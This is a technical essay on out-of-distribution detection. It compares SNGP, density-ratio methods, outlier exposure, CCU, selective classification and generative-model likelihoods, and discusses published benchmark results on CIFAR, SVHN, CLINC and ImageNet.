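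To keep α small, SNGP uses spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit c. The theorem requires a limit below 1, and Liu and colleagues used 0.95 for BERT. For their image network they used 6, which no longer guarantees the lower bound, because a tight limit hurt accuracy. They note that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and leave open whether another mechanism preserves the distances. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still sets the limit to 6 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

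### The results in 2020 and 2022

On the ovals and moons, SNGP's uncertainty was low near the training points and high elsewhere, much like that of an exact Gaussian process. With the new output layer but no spectral normalisation, uncertainty still depended strongly on the decision boundary. The main plots in the 2020 version don't compare the methods quite evenly, because they show the variance of the logits for the Gaussian-process models but a measure based on class probabilities for the ensemble and dropout. When Liu and colleagues plotted the probability-based measure for every method in an appendix, the boundary had more influence on SNGP's uncertainty too. The 2022 version uses one probability-based measure for all methods, and SNGP still resembles the exact Gaussian process.

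For images, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as OOD datasets. They then repeated the test with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. For text, they used CLINC, a dataset of requests collected by Larson and colleagues, with its 150 supported intents as ID. The ensembles had ten members.

| ID data | OOD data | AUPR, 2020: plain / ensemble / SNGP | AUROC, 2022: plain / ensemble / SNGP |
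|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.781 / 0.964 / 0.990 | 0.946 / 0.947 / 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.835 / 0.888 / 0.905 | 0.893 / 0.914 / 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.882 / 0.888 / 0.923 | 0.799 / 0.812 / 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.745 / 0.780 / 0.801 | 0.795 / 0.814 / 0.798 |
| CLINC, supported | CLINC, out of scope | 0.757 / 0.862 / 0.880 | 0.897 / 0.964 / 0.969 |

SNGP came first in every row in the 2020 version, but in the 2022 version it was behind the ensemble whenever one CIFAR dataset served as OOD data for the other. The 2022 CLINC results add no new evidence because they repeat the 2020 figures for these three methods.

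The two versions use different measures, so the image numbers are not directly comparable. AUPR depends on the proportions of ID and OOD images, a problem that *ConflictGuide* (2026) avoids in its own SNGP tests by using equal numbers of each. The detection score also changed. For images, the 2020 version uses the Dempster–Shafer score, which measures uncertainty as

K / (K + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

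where z₁ to z_K are the logits. Softmax confidence, used in the 2022 table, ignores the overall level of the logits. It is 0.94 for logits of 4, 1 and 0 and also for 14, 11 and 10. The Dempster–Shafer uncertainty is far lower for the larger set, which suits a model whose logits shrink with distance.

Going back to the old score does not restore the old ranking, though. With the Dempster–Shafer score, the AUROC results in the 2022 appendix put SNGP ahead of the plain network on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.982 to 0.954) but behind it on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (0.784 to 0.804).

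The plain network's AUROC of 0.781 in the first row also looks odd. In 2020, adding spectral normalisation alone raised it to 0.974, but in 2022 the same change moved AUROC from 0.946 to 0.945. The wide gap between the plain network and SNGP in the first row is therefore a poor guide to how much SNGP improves on the plain network.

It is also unclear whether spectral normalisation helps much on images. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian-process layer alone reached 0.964 against SVHN and 0.902 against CIFAR-100, while full SNGP reached 0.960 and 0.902. On CLINC, both parts seemed to help. AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.922 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.941 with the Gaussian-process layer alone and 0.969 with both.

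The 2022 version adds a harder test. A network learns to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences come from 60 classes discovered later. AUROC was 0.640 for the plain network, 0.671 for an ensemble of five and 0.672 for SNGP.

SNGP is still a common baseline. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), it matches a deep ensemble's OOD detection with little more computation than a single network. The 2022 figures support this for SVHN, CLINC and the bacteria data, but not when one CIFAR dataset is tested against the other. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP gave more evenly spread predictions for OOD images than a plain network. That helps detection only if its predictions for ID images don't spread out just as much.

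No ranking of detectors seems likely to hold everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that which scores work best depends on the network and the size of the shift. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. Similarly, in the 2022 results, SNGP's gains over the plain network are larger on SVHN than between the two CIFAR collections.

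### Which distance?

The split between R and the rest of the input space does not distinguish near inputs from far ones. Distance awareness requires a metric, and choosing one means deciding which differences between inputs matter.

A detector that counts changed words would accept "What temperature should I roast a chicken at?" because it is close to "What temperature should I expect tomorrow?", and would flag the weather question "Grim out there later?" because it is far from almost every training question. A detector that compares meanings would correctly flag the first and accept the second, but it would also accept weather questions in German, which lie outside the support if all the training messages were in English.

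Liu and colleagues ask for a "suitable" metric and suggest similarity of meaning for text, but spectral normalisation acts on a network's raw input, such as pixel values. In the 2022 version, they argue that a network that preserves pixel distances within constant factors also preserves distances in meaning, within looser factors that can differ for every pair of inputs. Suppose image A is 10 units from a training photograph in pixels and 1 unit in meaning, while image B is 1 unit away in pixels and 10 in meaning. A network that exactly preserves pixel distances satisfies the looser bounds for both images, but it places A farther from the photograph than B, even though A is closer in meaning. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the network orders inputs correctly by their distance in meaning, which a detector needs.

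One of the 2022 results suggests this matters in practice. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features vary. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.891 with the plain network's features but 0.742 with SNGP's. Liu and colleagues think the Gaussian-process models probably kept information about image backgrounds, which distorted the score. Correcting for the distance to the training data as a whole raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.899.

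Training the network to ignore certain differences between images worked better than limiting its weights with spectral normalisation. AugMix trains on altered copies of images whose content stays the same. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the network with only a Gaussian-process layer from 0.964 to 0.978 against SVHN, and from 0.902 to 0.927 against CIFAR-100. Spectral normalisation had improved neither result. The people who chose AugMix's alterations supplied part of the distance metric, because they decided which differences between images the network should ignore.

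Even the labels near-OOD and far-OOD depend on this choice. Liu and colleagues treated SVHN as far-OOD for both CIFAR collections. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space, and placed SVHN in a middle group for CIFAR but in the far group for the TinyImageNet collection.

A metric still gives no information about labels unless labels change slowly with distance. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) makes such an assumption for functions with numerical outputs. If the true function and the prediction agree at a training point, and each changes by at most L per unit of distance, they can differ by at most 2L times the distance from that point. The paper uses straight-line distance, partly because it takes little computation.

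Uncertainty that rises gradually with distance makes sense only if nearby inputs tend to have related labels. The minimax argument doesn't assume this. Its opponent can change the label immediately outside R, so the minimax prediction jumps to uniform at the edge of R.

### Which test sets fit the split?

A test set fits the disjoint-support model if the ID distribution could never have produced its OOD inputs. For the uniform prediction to make sense too, the labels of those inputs should be unrelated to the ID classes.

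Strictly speaking, the two ovals fail the support condition. Liu and colleagues drew them from Gaussian distributions, which have some density at every point of the plane, so R is the whole plane and no point lies outside it. The OOD cloud lies where training points are extremely rare.

SVHN pairs much better with CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. A photograph of a house number normally has no correct label among them. However, the two datasets also come from different sources, and a detector can exploit that difference.

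CIFAR-100 is different because it includes pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a class called "truck". Even if CIFAR-10 contained no pickup trucks, so that the supports were disjoint, the labels would still be linked. With ten classes, the uniform prediction has a Brier loss of 0.90 whatever the label. If "truck" counts as correct for a pickup, a prediction that gives "truck" 0.8 and divides the rest equally has a loss of 0.04.

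Liu and colleagues exclude this case from their minimax analysis, yet they use the same pair of datasets to test a detector motivated by that analysis. When AUROC is computed, every pickup truck counts as an input the detector should flag, so a confident "truck" lowers the score. If a detector scores 0.90 on this pair, the missing 0.10 therefore reflects both real failures and some reasonable answers, in unknown proportions.

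On CLINC, the labels fit the model well, because an assistant can't carry out a request that none of the 150 intents covers. The training fits less well. BERT had learned from a large amount of general text before it was trained on CLINC, so the out-of-scope requests do not come from a region where the network had no data. Liu and colleagues rely on this earlier training when they apply spectral normalisation to only one of BERT's layers, because they consider the others good enough at preserving distances already. The CLINC result is therefore weak evidence about detectors trained only on data from R.

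With the bacteria, the supports may overlap. Related species can share stretches of DNA, so the same short sequence could come from a known class or from one discovered later. If that happens often enough, part of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC is unavoidable for any detector, because no score can separate identical inputs.

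## Letting the two distributions overlap

Someone who types "How hot will it get?" into the weather chatbot may be asking about tomorrow afternoon or about a new frying pan. Because the input is identical in both cases, no division of the input space into regions can classify both correctly. An overlapping mixture allows for this by letting the ID and OOD distributions both produce the same input, with different densities. A detector can then determine at most the probability that the input is ID.

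### From densities to a probability

Write p_ID(x) and p_OOD(x) for the two densities at x, and α for the OOD share. Among all incoming inputs, those that are ID and equal to x have density (1 − α) p_ID(x), and those that are OOD and equal to x have density α p_OOD(x). Bayes' rule divides the first by the total:

P(ID | x) = (1 − α) p_ID(x) / ((1 − α) p_ID(x) + α p_OOD(x))

Suppose "How hot will it get?" makes up 2 in every 2,000 weather questions and 3 in every 2,000 other messages. If half of all messages are OOD, a message with that wording has a 2/5, or 0.4, probability of being a weather question. If only 1% are OOD, the probability is 0.985.

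The hard split is the special case of the mixture in which the two distributions have disjoint supports. One of the two densities is then zero at every input that can occur, so the formula gives 1 or 0 regardless of the OOD share.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, built a classifier on this formula. They assume that OOD inputs have nothing to do with the task, so that each of the K labels is equally likely for them:

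p(y | x) = p(y | x, ID) · P(ID | x) + (1/K) · P(OOD | x)

This formula resembles that of Liu and colleagues, but it keeps the condition "given x" that theirs dropped, so it is a true blend. If "How hot will it get?" is a weather question, it is certainly about temperature. When half of all messages are OOD, the blend gives "temperature" a probability of 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6.

### The best attainable result

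Overlap between the two distributions limits the AUROC that any detector can achieve. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs evenly over the interval from 0.8 to 1.8. A fifth of each distribution falls between 0.8 and 1, where the two densities are equal. A random ID input and a random OOD input both fall there with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. No detector can tell which input in such a pair is OOD, so it orders half of these pairs correctly on average. Even if it orders all other pairs correctly, its AUROC is 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98.

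FPR95 has a floor for the same reason. Only 80% of ID inputs lie outside the overlap, so a detector that accepts 95% of all ID inputs must accept at least three quarters of the overlap, and therefore at least 15% of OOD inputs. More training data or a larger network cannot change either number.

In general, the best score is the density ratio r(x) = p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x). A detector that may accept only a fixed share of OOD inputs should accept the inputs with the highest r, because that is where it gains the most ID inputs for each OOD input it accepts. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Know When to Abstain* (2025) also applies to separating a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes.

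P(ID | x) gives the same ranking as r. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by (1 − α) p_OOD(x) turns it into

P(ID | x) = r / (r + α/(1 − α))

which rises whenever r rises. The OOD share changes every probability but never the order of two inputs. A developer who only wants a good ranking can therefore train a detector without knowing α.

### Different methods, same ranking

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this to compare methods that look unrelated. They call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, and prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such a function leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on how the score orders inputs. To prove the converse, they take an ID distribution that always produces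 one input and an OOD distribution that always produces another. AUROC is then 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how the score orders the two inputs, so scores with equal AUROCs for every such pair must order all inputs the same way. Equivalent scores also have the same FPR95.

The equivalence of r and P(ID | x) is their Lemma 2. (The main text misprints it, with the OOD density twice in the denominator. The first of the two should be the ID density, as it is in the appendix.)

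Scoring an image by its ID density alone is a special case. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the OOD distribution is uniform noise, p_OOD(x) is 1 everywhere and r equals the ID density. Ranking images by their true density is therefore the same as ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID images from noise. Such a classifier is unlikely to recognise an unfamiliar photograph as OOD. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.00 against uniform noise but averaged 0.46 over seven other datasets, which is no better than guessing. Trained density models also fail on many of these datasets.

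Other detectors learn from a stand-in set of OOD examples, usually a large and varied collection of images. The most direct is a discriminator, a classifier that separates ID from OOD. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it outputs P(ID | x), where the stand-in distribution serves as OOD. Two less obvious methods have the same optimum.

- A background class is an extra class, number K + 1, for all the stand-in images. The ideal classifier gives this class the probability P(OOD | x), so one minus that probability is P(ID | x).
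- Energy-based detection uses the energy −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where the z's are the logits. Training pushes the energy down to a lower margin for ID images and up to a higher margin for stand-in images. This need not interfere with classification, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. At the optimum, the energy falls in a straight line from the higher margin to the lower one as P(ID | x) goes from 0 to 1.

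The Dempster–Shafer score that Liu and colleagues used for SNGP depends on the same sum of exponentials, so for any network it ranks inputs exactly as the energy does. But SNGP's training includes no OOD examples, so that ranking need not follow P(ID | x).

### Outlier exposure ranks differently

Outlier exposure trains an ordinary classifier with K classes to be accurate on ID data and to have low confidence on the stand-in data. Its loss is the usual log loss on ID images plus λ times a penalty on stand-in images. The penalty is smallest when the prediction is uniform across the K classes. The detection score is the softmax confidence.

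Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction under this loss is the blend in Meinke and Hein's formula, with λ in the place of α/(1 − α). Let c(x) be the probability of the likeliest class if x is ID. Three scores then follow from the same two ingredients:

s₁ = P(ID | x)

s₂ = P(ID | x) · c(x)

s₃ = P(ID | x) · (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

The first is the optimum that the discriminator, the background class and the energy share. The second is the highest probability that a classifier with a background class gives to any of its K ordinary classes. The third is the confidence under outlier exposure. For three messages, with K = 3 and invented probabilities, they come to:

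| Message | P(ID given x) | c(x) | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow? | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Grim out there later? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| How hot will it get? | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

"Grim out there later?" is vague but probably a weather question. "How hot will it get?" is probably not a weather question, though its label would be obvious if it were one. The scores s₁ and s₂ rank the vague question higher, while s₃ ranks it lower. If c(x) for the vague question fell from 0.5 to 0.4, its s₂ score would drop to 0.36, and s₂ would also rank it lower.

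In an extreme example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. Each coin has a national side and a common side that is the same everywhere, and half the photographs show the common side. The OOD images are poker chips. For the common side, the best prediction gives each country probability 1/K, so s₃ is 1/K. It is also 1/K for a poker chip, although coins and chips are easy to tell apart. Half the coins therefore tie with the chips, which gives s₃ an AUROC of 0.75, while ideal versions of s₁ and s₂ reach 1.

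If the OOD inputs encountered in use come from the stand-in distribution, no score beats s₁. But they rarely do, and c(x) may help when they don't, because it does not depend on the stand-in data.

### What happened on CIFAR

To test the theory, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks of the same design with each method. The stand-in data were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to CIFAR size. They tested on seven other datasets, including two kinds of artificial noise, when CIFAR-10 was ID, and on six when CIFAR-100 was ID. The table gives FPR95 in percent (lower is better). The "Discriminator" in the table shares its hidden layers with a classifier.

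| Method and score | CIFAR-10, mean of seven | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against held-out OpenImages | CIFAR-100, mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, confidence | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 63.7 | 67.6 |
| Energy, s₁ | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 1.4 | 35.9 |
| Background class, s₁ | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 0.1 | 31.1 |
| Discriminator, s₁ | 19.6 | 4.7 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
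| Background class, s₂ | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 33.3 |
| Discriminator with classifier, s₂ | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 | 0.6 | 33.0 |
| Outlier exposure, s₃ | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 3.5 | 35.0 |

On average, the methods that use stand-in data performed similarly to one another and far better than the plain classifier. Most of them rejected every noise image, which inflates their averages. Against CIFAR-100, every s₁ score did worse than the plain classifier's confidence, and s₂ and s₃ were only slightly better. On held-out OpenImages photographs, where the test data match the stand-in data, the discriminator was almost perfect, as expected from the theory.

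The choice of stand-in data mattered far more than the choice of score. Another set of experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets were taken, as the stand-in data. (Its creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures.) The discriminator's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 77.5% to 24.7%, although the two setups also altered the training images differently.

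With SVHN's house numbers as stand-in data, the discriminator had an FPR95 of 0% on SVHN and an average of 73% on seven other datasets. It accepted every image of uniform noise. Adding the classifier's confidence, as in s₂, lowered the average to 46%. With a background class, however, s₂ did worse than s₁ (63% against 54%).

A discriminator learns any difference between its two training sets, even an accidental one. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the ID and stand-in images had been shrunk with different resizing methods, the discriminator would reach 100% accuracy in training by recognising the method, and would learn nothing useful about other datasets.

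Stand-in data can also be too similar to the ID data. In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied methods that generate OOD images but sometimes produce ID content, such as a horse when "horse" is an ID class. They found that FPR95 rose with the share of such images. Contamination with ordinary ID images would not harm the ideal s₁. If these images make up a share m of the stand-in data, the discriminator learns the ratio r / (1 − m + m·r), which still rises with r, so the ranking is unchanged. The harm must therefore come from imperfect training, from the way s₃ mixes in c(x), or from generated horses that don't look like the ID ones. Zheng and colleagues return to disjoint supports by drawing their image generator's inputs from two separate regions, so that the generated "ID" and "OOD" images cannot coincide.

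### Guaranteed low confidence far from the data

Meinke and Hein wanted a remedy for networks whose confidence approaches 1 far from the training data. Their method, CCU, trains a classifier together with two density models, one for ID and one for stand-in OOD data. Each is a sum of 100 bell curves with different centres. In the blend formula, p(y | x, ID) can be at most 1, so with α = 0.5 the confidence can never exceed

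(r + 1/K) / (r + 1)

whatever the network does. To get a guarantee, one has to show that r becomes small.

If the ID and OOD densities are bell curves centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then r(x) = 2·exp(−3x²/8), which shrinks away from 0 because the ID curve is narrower. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence is 0.70 at x = 0, 0.16 at x = 3 and 0.1002 at x = 5, close to the 0.1 of a uniform prediction. Meinke and Hein prove that confidence also approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes, when the densities are sums of bell curves, and they give a distance from the training data beyond which it stays within any chosen margin of 1/K.

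The proof needs every OOD curve to be wider than every ID curve, and training enforces this by making the OOD curves at least twice as wide. If the ID curves were wider instead, r would grow without limit and the ceiling on confidence would rise to 1. The guarantee thus comes from assuming that an input far from the training data is much more likely to be OOD than ID.

Because pixel values are bounded, the relevant result for images is a second one, which caps the confidence over a whole ball around a chosen point. The bound computes the numerator of r as if the point had moved towards every ID centre by the ball's radius, and the denominator as if it had moved away from every OOD centre by the same distance. There may be no point in the ball that does both, so the bound may be higher than necessary.

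Meinke and Hein turned this into a worst-case test. They generated 200 images of uniform noise, and around each they drew the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. They then searched each ball for the image that gave each method its highest confidence, taking 500 small steps from each of 50 starting points. None of the balls contained a training or test image.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.988 against ordinary uniform noise and 0.000 against the images the search found. All 200 searches ended at an image to which outlier exposure gave higher confidence than to the median CIFAR-10 test image. CCU's AUROC was 1.000 in both cases. The bound alone guarantees only 0.947, because CCU's confidence was below 1.1/K for 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

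CCU could not fail this test, because the balls were chosen so that its bound holds inside them. The other methods' results still show that a high AUROC on random noise is weak evidence of a high AUROC on the noise nearby. One of these methods, ACET, includes such a search in its training and reached 0.999 without any guarantee. When Meinke and Hein retrained it around uniform noise, with a differently shaped search region, its AUROC fell to 0.359.

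The guarantee also gives no advantage on realistic OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CCU had an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100, slightly below outlier exposure's 0.988 and 0.953.

### One test set, one OOD distribution

The density ratio contains p_OOD, so the best detector for one OOD distribution may perform badly on another. In the interval example, ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs between 0.8 and 1.8. The score −x, which is higher for smaller inputs, reaches the maximum AUROC of 0.98. If the OOD inputs instead lie between −0.8 and 0.2, the maximum is still 0.98, but the score −x gets 0.02.

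A developer who doesn't know which side the OOD inputs will come from could score each input by its closeness to 0.5. This gives an AUROC of 0.96 in both cases. That is lower than the AUROC of −x on the first test set, so a benchmark with only that test set would rank −x higher, which is the wrong ranking for anyone who might encounter inputs like those in the second. Adding test sets helps only with the distributions they represent, and overlap also leads to proofs that no learner can succeed on some families of distributions.

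When the distributions overlap, an AUROC below 1 is harder to interpret than under the disjoint-support model, where every error is avoidable. If we knew the true densities, we could compare a detector's AUROC with the best possible one. Nobody knows these densities for photographs or DNA sequences, so an AUROC of 0.90 could come from a poor detector or from one that is close to the best possible.

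### When most flags are wrong

In the ten-message example, 96% of flags were wrong when only 1% of messages were OOD. A much better detector might flag 5% of weather questions and 90% of OOD messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 that are OOD and 495 of the 9,900 weather questions, so about 85% of its flags would still be wrong. If 10% of the messages were OOD, 33% of its flags would be wrong. To get half its flags right when 1% of messages are OOD, it would have to flag only 0.9% of weather questions instead of 5%.

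Benchmarks with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs hide this. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a similar case in detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with only 13% of an ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector's precision on three collections of data. Precision was 1.00 and 0.91 in two collections where 100% and 82% of the items were actual positives, and 0.18 in a third where only 10.5% were. Using the average precision of the first two to estimate the third would have given a figure five times too high. Bayes' rule, applied with the third collection's prevalence, predicted 0.177, and the measured value was 0.183.

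### Putting the costs into the objective

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how much harm a false flag does and how much a missed OOD input does. A chatbot may also need to abstain on a weather question, because it could get the label wrong. Selective classification is the study of classifiers that decline inputs they would probably get wrong. Several researchers have combined it with OOD detection.

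Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assign a cost to each outcome and derive the rule with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, answering an OOD message costs 1, flagging a weather question costs 0.3, and everything else costs nothing. The chatbot should then answer if

e(x) + (α/(1 − α)) · g(x) ≤ 0.3

where e(x) is the probability that its label is wrong if x is ID, and g(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) is the density ratio turned upside down.

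The probabilities in the table of three messages assumed that half of all messages are OOD. "Grim out there later?" then has a total of 0.5 + 0.11 = 0.61, and "How hot will it get?" has 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the chatbot should flag both. If only 1% of messages are OOD, the totals are 0.50 and 0.015, which reverses their order, and the chatbot should flag the first message and answer the second. Once wrong labels carry a penalty, the OOD share affects the ranking as well as the threshold.

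This makes the usual measures unreliable. In a synthetic example by Franc and colleagues, three detectors had AUROCs of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.76. The order was reversed on OSCR, which also depends on whether accepted ID inputs get the right label, with scores of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86. A detector that combined e(x) and g(x) matched the best value on both measures.

In practice the OOD share is often unknown and may change from week to week. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) removes the need to know it. The detector must accept a minimum share of ID inputs, and subject to that it minimises a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted. The best score is again e(x) plus a multiple of g(x), but the multiple no longer depends on α.

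Either way one needs g(x), and one cannot estimate it from ID data alone without further assumptions. Franc and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled inputs a deployed system receives, which are a mixture of ID and OOD data. They train a classifier to tell known ID inputs from this mixture and then correct for the ID inputs in it. The correction works only if the OOD distribution is not a mixture that includes the ID distribution. The two bell curves from the CCU example violate this condition. The wide curve is at least half as high as the narrow one everywhere, so one could describe its inputs as half ID data and half something else.

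They tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the area under a curve of the combined error, where lower is better. With SSB-hard, a set of similar-looking classes, as the OOD data, the area was 6.4% for the combined score, 17.5% for softmax confidence and 14.3% for the estimated density ratio alone. However, the OOD images in the unlabelled mixture came from the same dataset as those in the test, so g(x) was estimated for the same OOD distribution that the test used.

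Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, tested what happens when it isn't. Their objective limits the total share of inputs the system may decline, as a team with a fixed number of human reviewers might. The best rule again combines e(x) and g(x). They also show how softmax confidence can fail completely. If every known class is equally likely for every input, the confidence is the same everywhere, however likely the input is to belong to an unknown class.

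With CIFAR-100 as ID, they compared a version that learns g(x) from unlabelled data containing OOD images with versions that replace g(x) with existing detection scores computed without OOD data. When the OOD images in training and testing came from the same dataset, the version that learned g(x) had the lowest combined error on five of seven datasets. When they came from different datasets, it was best in only three of ten comparisons.

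## Image models that find unfamiliar pictures more likely

A developer who has only ID data cannot compute the density ratio, but can estimate the ID density and flag inputs where it is low. This requires a generative model, which learns a distribution from examples and can draw new samples from it. An image's likelihood is the density that the model assigns to it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, then a leading image model. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f so that the lists for training images look like samples from a standard Gaussian, with density p_Z. The log-likelihood of an image is then

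log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f spreads a small neighbourhood over a large volume, the probability density in that neighbourhood must be high.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

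| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

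Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar pictures. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10 using flow matching, a more recent method. With likelihood as the detection score, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.105. This means that when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with an SVHN image of a house number, the house number had the higher likelihood about nine times in ten.

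Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a similar ordering within CIFAR-10. They ranked its test images by estimated density under several networks, including a diffusion model and iGPT, which predicts an image piece by piece as a language model predicts text. Plain, smooth images ranked highest. For four of the networks, the rank correlation between estimated density and how well an image compresses as a JPEG file was between 0.58 and 0.90. One network, DINOv2, showed a clear ordering on larger images but not on CIFAR-10.

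### Where the samples fall

The models in the 2018 experiments never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though they assigned high density to pictures of house numbers. Both can be true because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, and the distance itself is about √3072, or 55.4. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density at 55.4, but the region around the centre has so little volume that nobody will ever draw a sample from it.

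Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed typicality as the explanation. A model's samples come from its typical set, where −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy. Images of house numbers might have a high density and still lie outside that set.

A second Gaussian shows how this could make a detector fail. Suppose the OOD data have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. They lie about 27.7 units from the centre, where the ID density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times its value at 55.4 units. A detector that knows the ID density exactly and flags low values would have an AUROC of essentially 0. If it instead flagged values that were unusually high or low, its AUROC would be essentially 1. The typicality test does this by measuring how far an input's log-likelihood is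 from the training average.

The Gaussian is only an analogy for what happens in Glow. After Glow's transformation, SVHN's house numbers had a slightly lower density under the Gaussian than CIFAR-10 photographs did, and their higher overall likelihood came from the stretching term. That term doesn't fully explain the effect, which persisted in a version of Glow where the term is the same for every image. For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation in which data with smaller pixel variance get higher likelihood, and they wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

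Variance cannot be the general explanation. Lu and colleagues added faint noise to SVHN, which raised its pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. That was enough to push its likelihood under an ordinary Glow model below that of CIFAR-10. (They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but the other figures fit only if 0.0064 is the standard deviation, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.)

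The typicality test improves detection in some cases. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it raised AUROC against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790. But against CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it scored 0.421, slightly worse than plain likelihood. The images it rated as most OOD in the SVHN test were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

### Blaming the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical-set explanation puts pictures of house numbers inside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. They would not expect even infinitely many samples from that distribution to include one. If they are right, the distribution's true density is zero at every such picture, and any higher density the model assigns is estimation error. They acknowledge that nobody can test their assumption.

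They also draw two consequences from overlap. The first is that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly. This is true, but a detector may still make very few errors. The two Gaussians above overlap everywhere, yet distance from the centre separates them almost perfectly.

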